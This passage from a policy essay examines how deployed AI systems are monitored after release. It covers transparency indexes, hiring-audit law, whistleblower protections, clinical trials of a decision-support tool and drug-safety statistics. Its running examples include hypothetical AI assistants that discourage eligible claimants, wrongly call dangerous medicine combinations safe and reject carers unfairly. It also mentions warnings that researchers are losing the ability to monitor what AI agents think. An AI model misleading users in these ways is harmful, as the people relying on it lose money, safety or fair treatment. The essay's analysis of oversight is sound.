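The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Wan and colleagues describe this as a reversal of earlier progress, but the two averages are not directly comparable. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The researchers had also made some of the others stricter and assessed a different group of companies. Some companies stopped disclosing things they used to publish, which is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The same caution about comparing the averages applies to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which repeats the finding that transparency declined.

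Companies disclosed little about what happened after release. They met 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact, compared with 69% of those on acceptable-use policies. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Companies met 43% of the indicators on post-deployment monitoring, but these cover things like incident reporting, rewards for finding flaws and ways to send feedback, so a company could meet them all without checking whether a hiring tool built on its model was unfair.

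Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of their models' risks at the time of release. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas results on risks could make lawsuits more likely. They did not test this explanation, though it fits the model above. Legal and commercial pressure can't explain everything, because IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The index measures only disclosure, so a company that monitors its system closely but publishes nothing would score badly.

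### New York City's hiring law

The hotel chain has even less reason than its vendor to examine the hiring tool. Its customers are unlikely to ask how it chose the night manager. It also depends on the vendor for evidence. Wright and colleagues note that most employers lease their hiring tools, and that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the training data and software needed for an audit.

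New York City has tried to change employers' incentives by requiring audits. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers some automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool each year for racial and gender bias. They must also post the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't require the tool to pass any standard of fairness. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

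In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, Wright and colleagues found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same tool and only one of them be covered, and each decides for itself which side of the line it is on. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

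- the employer doesn't use such a tool;
- it doesn't know about the law;
- it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- it is still waiting for an auditor;
- it has an audit but is withholding the results;
- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply visibly, but not those that break the law. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One of the others had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and compliance may differ in other kinds of work.

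In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 reported ratios fell below the regulators' 80% warning level. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools, if not most, fell below that level, and several had clients that paid for an audit and did not post it. Selective posting could explain the difference. Suppose half of 100 audited tools fail. If all 50 employers with good results post them, and only one with a bad result does, 98% of the public audits will be favourable.

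An employer that posts a bad audit gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and no federal rule protects it in return. If it posts nothing, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues say lawsuits can cost much more, although the case they cite, against iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000. The stronger argument for posting nothing is that the employer is unlikely to pay the maximum fine. At a 5% chance, the expected cost would be only about $27,000.

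The New York State Comptroller's review of the law's first two years supports the view that fines were unlikely. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department identified one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Those were not confirmed violations, but the size of the difference suggests that the department did not check carefully. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

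### Public agencies and researchers

Public agencies fail to check AI systems partly because they lack expertise. That doesn't fully explain what happened in New York, because DLA Piper reports that the department judged possible violations without consulting the city's own technology office.

Agencies may also have something to lose by looking. Suppose the council searches for the 100 eligible residents its benefits assistant discouraged from claiming last year, and each was owed £600 off their local tax. The council would have to give up £60,000 and admit the mistake in public. If it doesn't search, it keeps the money and nobody complains. An honest council might search anyway, but the officer who proposes it will have to explain the cost to her manager.

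State auditors don't bear these costs, and finding other agencies' mistakes is their job. One of the Comptroller's audits found insufficient central guidance and oversight of AI in New York's state agencies, whose systems include tools that monitor prisoners' phone calls, according to Government Technology. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that another audit pointed to New York City's reliance on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its report in March had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were reporting more fully or just using more AI.

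Academic researchers gain from publishing a surprising result, but they may need the company's help to get it. Only five of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index disclosed giving outside researchers free credits to use their models. Wright and colleagues cite work showing that firms have an incentive to share data when they expect favourable results. A researcher who publishes a harsh finding may therefore worry about losing access for her next project, much as an auditor may worry about losing her next contract.

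Researchers may also hope to work for the companies they study. One lead contributor to the Transparency Index took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that the scores were already final and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Such disclosures help readers judge a study, but they can't show which studies a researcher decided not to start.

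### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about a fault that no outsider could find, but she could lose far more than she gains by reporting it. Suppose that reporting a problem gives an engineer a 5% chance of losing a job worth $2 million in future pay and shares. Her expected loss is $100,000, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers.

Whistleblower laws are meant to make speaking up less risky. California's SB 53 forbids frontier model developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company.

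The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who discovered that a hiring agent was rejecting carers would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and it covers some public disclosures, for example when the danger is imminent. These laws are less useful when a system does harm that no law clearly forbids.

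The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three allege that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

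Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. The three fired researchers also said they were not the source of an article in The Information about security concerns, according to Geo News's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

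In a statement on 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. Privacy may be a fair reason to withhold details, but without them outsiders cannot check OpenAI's account or the researchers'.

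The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied in its statement that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company, but this leaves open why it fired the three.

The effect on other employees may be the same whoever is right. If they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to say less to outside evaluators, even about things they are allowed to discuss. SB 53's whistleblower protections might not help them, because organisations such as METR aren't on its list of recipients for protected disclosures. Korbak's internal warnings might have qualified for protection, depending on his role, what he told managers and how specific a danger he described.

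### What makes organisations look

Companies have reasons to monitor their systems. Finding errors early lets them fix the problems before customers leave, and engineers need usage data to improve the product. These reasons are strongest for faults that paying customers notice, such as a chatbot failing to load. They are weaker when a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient about chest pain, because the patient may be pleased with the answer.

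Business customers may demand more information from companies than consumers do. The three highest-scoring companies in the Transparency Index all sell mainly to businesses, though the index doesn't establish that this demand caused their higher scores. However, one company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

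An insurer could make running the study the cheaper choice for the hiring vendor by charging €150,000 less to vendors that ran it. Insurance that covered the whole €800,000 would also remove the vendor's main reason for avoiding the study. But if the insurer raised the premium of any vendor that reported a fault, the vendor would again have a reason not to look for one.

Investors in the vendor could push for or against a study. Those who plan to keep their shares for years have reason to want faults found before thousands of applicants can sue, but those who hope to sell next month may prefer that nobody starts one.

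Buyers have the most direct influence if they act together. Suppose each of the vendor's 50 employer clients brings it €10,000 in profit. If one threatens to leave unless the vendor runs the study, the vendor can afford to lose it. If 15 do, refusing would cost the vendor €150,000, slightly more than it expects to lose by running the study.

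## The disciplines and institutions that could close the gaps

Even if customers forced the hiring agent's vendor to run a study, the vendor would still need to know how. Participants in NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. Rao and colleagues suggest that useful methods for monitoring AI may be going unnoticed because researchers developed them for other purposes. Medicine, transport and finance all have ways of finding harm that no single organisation can detect.

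### Choosing a measure and watching people work

Measurement science tests whether a number measures what people think it does. Two studies of AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, show why this is needed. In 2024, a clinician could press a button to send a patient's notes, without the name, to an OpenAI model and get advice.

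*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians rated 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits and judged that the tool had given potentially harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). Clinicians at least partly followed that advice in 67 of the 115 visits, although follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm.

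The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the panel looked only at the tool's longest type of answer, which made up 15% of its use. But clinicians who can't recognise harmful advice may well give it a thumbs-up, so their ratings are a poor measure of safety. A measurement scientist would define harm first, then check whether the ratings track it and whether two reviewers agree on the same record. Even agreement can mislead, because two reviewers who each flag 5% of records at random will agree on 90.5% of them.

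Vadlamani and colleagues point out that fairness in hiring at least has a numerical rule, the 80% ratio, while much work on AI safety relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. They suggest learning from environmental and financial law, which set specific limits for specific uses. Any such limit can distort behaviour, a problem NIST's participants raised as Goodhart's law. For example, a vendor that loses money for every complaint might make its complaint form harder to find.

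Researchers in human-computer interaction address another gap by studying what people do with an AI system's answers. Obong'o and colleagues combined logs from 258,106 visits with interviews and observation of staff. The logs showed that use of AI Consult rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but the interviews showed that clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. It therefore couldn't correct clinicians who skipped it and were confidently wrong, and the logs couldn't reveal this problem because they contained no advice for those visits.

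Ethnographers may spend months in a workplace. One who sat with the hotel chain's recruiters might notice that they open only the first three CVs on the agent's shortlist. But her presence might make them more careful, and a few offices can't represent every employer. Ethnography is therefore better for finding behaviour to measure than for measuring how common that behaviour is.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

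Penda Health later changed AI Consult so that it checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this version in a randomised trial between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They gave 52 clinicians access to the tool and left 51 without it. They randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had learned from the tool might treat the next patient differently even with the tool switched off.

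The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit, and physicians judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. The team included Penda Health staff, but neither the callers nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the tool.

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
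|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the trial doesn't establish that the tool helped. The adjusted estimate favours the tool even though the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with it. This may be because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without.

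It does make a large benefit unlikely. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

If the trial had measured only paperwork, it would have been judged a success. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) had already examined nearly the same tool in live care, and Agweyu and colleagues describe a study of about 40,000 visits in the same clinics that found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Better notes and fewer errors should eventually help patients, but the trial couldn't confirm that they did.

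The trial is also weak evidence about rare harms. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, but reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The team reports that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. When the results appeared in June 2026, the model behind the tool was more than a year old, and Agweyu and colleagues describe the results as a benchmark for a particular time.

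Even physicians can struggle to judge advice from notes alone, because the notes may omit a symptom. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this at two clinics in Nigeria by having physicians examine and treat the same patients as the health workers. The physicians then compared care plans written with and without AI, not knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check. This costs more than reading notes, but it can reveal mistakes that don't show up in them.

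### The reporting odds ratio

Few AI systems will have a trial of this size. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because the trials they require before approval are often too small to reveal rare side effects. They collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and epidemiologists look for unusual patterns in them. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a standard method, the reporting odds ratio, and newer alternatives.

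Suppose a national centre collected complaints about chatbots, including the one that sometimes calls a dangerous combination of medicines safe.

| | Reports of dangerous medicine advice | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot | *A* = 40 | *B* = 960 |
| Other chatbots | *C* = 100 | *D* = 9,900 |

For this chatbot, the odds that a report concerns medicine advice are 40 to 960, or 0.0417. For the others they are 100 to 9,900, or 0.0101. The reporting odds ratio is

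(*A*/*B*) / (*C*/*D*) = 0.0417 / 0.0101 ≈ 4.1.

*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives the usual 95% interval as

exp[ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*)].

Here the square root is 0.19, so the interval runs from about 2.8 to 6.0. Analysts often call a result a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower limit is above 1. *Interstitial pneumonia signals of apalutamide, darolutamide, and enzalutamide in FAERS and JADER* applied this rule to three cancer drugs. The chatbot's result easily meets both conditions.

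A signal is a reason to investigate, but it does not measure how often users report a harm, because the table counts reports rather than users. If this chatbot has four million users and the others have five million in total, its users reported the harm 10 times per million users, compared with 20 times per million for the others. Its reporting odds ratio would still be 4.1, because its users complain much less about everything else.

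The ratio can also change even if the harm doesn't. If half of the chatbot's other reports concerned a billing fault and the company fixed it, *B* would fall from 960 to 480 and the ratio would double to about 8.3. Forty extra reports after a news story would have the same effect. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) lists this "notoriety bias" as a weakness of drug reports, along with the fact that many side effects go unreported.

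A signal also does not prove that the chatbot caused harm. The chatbot might attract older people who take more medicines and so have more dangerous combinations to ask about. Some of the 40 users may have misunderstood a correct answer.

Some signals will arise by chance, as in outside tests of many traits. If analysts checked 1,000 pairs of products and harms with no real association, about 25 would have a lower limit above 1. Tan and colleagues describe newer methods that analyse all the pairs together and show how uncertain each result is. Reporting standards also help. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a 14-item checklist that 34 experts agreed on for publishing such studies. A checklist for AI would also need to include the model version, which isn't relevant to drug studies.

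Following up a signal is in one way easier for AI than for drugs. A tester can ask the chatbot the reported question hundreds of times without endangering anyone, as long as the company still runs the same version.

Reports are more informative when someone knows who used the system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of reports with its share of all users. Suppose people who took time off to care for children make up 10% of the hiring agent's applicants but 20% of those who complain of unfair rejection, a ratio of 2. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per unfair rejection as applicants in general, their risk of unfair rejection is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

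The weak point is the figure of 1.25, which nobody can estimate from the complaints alone. If carers are twice as ready to complain, the same data provide no evidence of unequal treatment. Dai and colleagues tested their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups already known to suffer more harm from a fraction of the data that had originally revealed them. The method needs a database tied to one system and a known population of users, so it wouldn't work on a general collection of AI incidents.

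### Tracing a fault through several organisations

Computer security has a method for reporting a confirmed flaw to those who can fix it. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to repair it and then publishes. If many products share the flaw, a coordination centre such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all their makers. A public identification number lets everyone check that they are discussing the same flaw.

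A centre like this could warn every council whose assistant misstates the savings rule because of a fault in the underlying model. According to Rao and colleagues, practitioners are now unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour if it isn't a security flaw. The security method would need some changes, because retraining a model may make an error rarer without removing it. A notice that the flaw is "fixed" should include the test questions and the error rates before and after retraining.

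Accident investigation deals with causes that lie in several organisations. An investigator into the council's wrong answers would secure the logs before anyone deleted them, build a timeline and ask what could have stopped the error at each point. She might find that the vendor had loaded an old copy of the savings rule and that a model update had then made the assistant more discouraging. She might also find that the council's contract gave it no conversations to check, and that its call centre had filed residents' complaints under "website problems". All three organisations could truthfully say they had followed their own procedures. If the council only replaced the vendor, the next assistant could fail in the same way.

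The law can give people who are harmed a fair chance to prove it. Due process generally means that a person learns about a decision, gets reasons and can challenge it before someone impartial. Courts can also decide who loses if evidence is missing. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has ordered. That could help a patient injured by a medical chatbot but not the rejected applicant, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

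### Counting people who never apply

Economists can sometimes find the effects of a system on people who appear in none of its records. Suppose that in the council's area, 700 of every 1,000 eligible households claim help with local tax, and this falls to 698 in the year after the assistant launches. In similar areas without an assistant, the number rises from 700 to 702. The two changes differ by four per 1,000, which would mean 80 missing claims in an area with 20,000 eligible households.

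This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that claims would have changed by the same amount everywhere without the assistant. A difference of 80 could also arise by chance in one area, so economists would need data from many councils. Official statisticians would have to supply the number of eligible households, which the council can't get from its own list of claimants. They could also use business surveys to ask about AI use that no developer can see, such as running open-weight models on private computers.

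Average effects can hide who gains and who loses. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 sales agents, in which a chatbot helped skilled agents most. In customer support, where a chatbot advised staff during conversations, novices gained most. A statistical office that published only average productivity would miss both results.

### Institutions that other fields have built

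Each of these methods needs somebody with the money and authority to use it year after year. The table compares the best-known institutional models from other fields with the newer AI institutes.

| Institution | Powers | Funding | Independence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety surveillance: US Food and Drug Administration | Companies must report serious side effects; it can order studies and new warnings, or withdraw approval | Taxes and industry fees | Government agency that depends partly on fees from companies it regulates | Finds rare side effects, but the painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before a trial led its maker to withdraw it |
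| Confidential reporting: US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Cannot punish; the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental breaches reported within ten days | The aviation regulator | NASA runs it and removes names | More than two million reports since 1976 |
| Accident board: US National Transportation Safety Board | Can seize evidence and issue subpoenas, but not order changes | Taxes | Separate from the transport regulators | Recipients have adopted most of its recommendations; investigations often take more than a year |
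| Overseer of auditors: US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Registers, inspects and punishes audit firms | Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers | The securities regulator appoints its board | Found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 |
| Secure data centres: US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers | Can admit approved researchers to confidential records; leaking data is a crime | Statistical agencies and host institutions | Agencies approve projects and check results before release | Decades of research on tax and employment records; approval can take months |
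| AI institute: UK AI Security Institute | Cannot compel companies to cooperate | Taxes | Part of a government department | Tests leading models by agreement with their developers |

Drug surveillance works partly because a tablet has a fixed formula and a known dose. An AI system can change overnight, and "using a chatbot" might mean asking it one question or talking to it for hours every day. People also use the same chatbot to write poems and explain tax rules, so its total number of users is a poor measure of how many were exposed to medicine advice. The number of conversations about medicines with each version would be a better measure, but only the developer can count those conversations.

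The drug Vioxx shows the weakness of relying on reports of individual cases. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are so common that a doctor had little reason to blame the drug for any one of them. Job rejections are even more common, so a rejected applicant has little reason to blame a hiring tool. US drug regulators now also use the Sentinel system, which, according to Tan and colleagues, searches health insurance claims for signals of harm. For hiring tools, the closest equivalent to those claims would be employers' records of everyone who applied.

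Confidential reporting suits pilots because they are trained to recognise a dangerous mistake and may lose their licence over it. A nurse who catches a tenfold overdose is in a similar position. A resident who believes a false answer from the council's assistant doesn't know that anything has gone wrong and faces no penalty. A confidential scheme would therefore help with near misses and faults that engineers notice, but not with most harm to the public. It would also need a regulator with penalties to waive, which many uses of AI lack.

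Accident boards investigate events that leave wreckage at a known time and place, whereas an unfair hiring tool may do a little harm to each of thousands of people. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, but the tool's vendor may replace the model several times before a board can publish its report. But failures such as a contract that blocks access to the logs remain when the model is replaced. The board's reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, a rule that could make AI companies more willing to talk to investigators.

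The accounting board's fees are compulsory, so a company can't punish it by withholding money. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and an AI version of the board would leave that conflict of interest in place unless the law changed it. Inspectors choose many of the audits they review for their risk, so the 46% figure isn't the failure rate of all audits. Financial auditors check a finished year's accounts against detailed rules, but someone auditing an AI system may have no agreed rules to apply, and the system may change soon after she approves it.

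Secure data centres could let outsiders study real conversations without taking copies away. But chatbot companies own their logs and can refuse to provide them, whereas statistical agencies already hold the records they share, often because a law required people to provide them. Conversations are also harder to anonymize than a column of salaries, and staff would have to check every quotation before a researcher could publish it.

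AI security institutes have the technical knowledge that the other bodies lack, but they mostly study what models could do rather than how a deployed system, such as a council's assistant, has affected people. They are also young and easy for ministers to redirect. NIST's monitoring report had eight authors, four of whom had left the agency by the time it was published.

### Cost, duplication, capture and surveillance

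Cost is the most practical objection. NIST's participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, and Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents easy to monitor. Trials for every product would be unaffordable, but a cheap screen based on reports of harm can help identify which products to test. If a trial costs €500,000, testing 1,000 products would cost €500 million, while testing only the 20 with the most worrying reports would cost €10 million. The screen would miss harms that nobody reports, so some of the money should go to testing products chosen at random.

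Companies also complain, with some reason, about duplication. A hospital's AI system might fall under a medical regulator, a data-protection authority and an AI authority, each with its own form. A single form sent to all three would remove much of the burden. Gaps between regulators are also a risk. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit, so a tool advising on thousands of patients had no device regulator. Requiring one body to accept any case the others decline would prevent this.

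Even a public overseer can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Former staff of the accounting board leaked confidential inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG, which paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI overseers would be especially vulnerable, because they would recruit from a small group of experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Compulsory fees and a waiting period before staff can join a company would help. So would the accident board's practice of letting manufacturers help collect facts but excluding them from the analysis. These measures wouldn't eliminate the risk of capture, which is a reason to let outside researchers check an overseer's work.

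The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. A national store of conversations would attract police, hackers and litigants, and a court could order its contents handed over, as with ChatGPT's logs. Researchers can avoid creating such a store by running their analysis on each company's servers and taking away only the results. Where they must pool records, a statute can protect people better than a company's promise. US census law, for example, forbids government agencies and courts from using people's answers against them. A future legislature could still change the law, so it is safest not to collect names unless the study needs them.

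The table matches each of the main gaps to a discipline, an institution and a legal power. An inexpensive first step would be to require developers to disclose version numbers and how much their systems are used for each purpose, because epidemiologists, testers and accident investigators all need that information.

| Gap | Discipline | Institution | Legal power it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody agrees how to measure a harm | Measurement science | AI institute or standards body | To require tested measures for high-risk uses |
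| Logs don't show what people do with the answers | Human-computer interaction, ethnography | Universities working with deployers | To enter publicly funded workplaces, with the consent of those observed |
| Reports can't be turned into rates | Epidemiology | Reporting centre modelled on drug safety | To demand version numbers and counts of relevant use |
| Staff keep quiet about near misses | Accident investigation | Confidential reporting service | To protect reporters' names and waive penalties for honest mistakes |
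| Other deployers never hear of a known fault | Computer security | Coordination centre | To make developers warn their customers, and to protect good-faith testers |
| Causes lie in several companies | Accident investigation | Independent accident board | To preserve logs and compel evidence from every company involved |
| People who never apply appear in no log | Economics, official statistics | Statistical office with a secure data centre | To link records of AI use to benefit, tax and employment records |
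| AI use leaves no record with a developer | Official statistics | Statistical office | To include AI use in compulsory business surveys |
| The public can't check an audit | Law, measurement science | Overseer of AI auditors | To inspect auditors' evidence, including passages a company has redacted |
| A person harmed can't prove it | Law | Courts and regulators | To order disclosure, and to presume a fault if the company withholds evidence |
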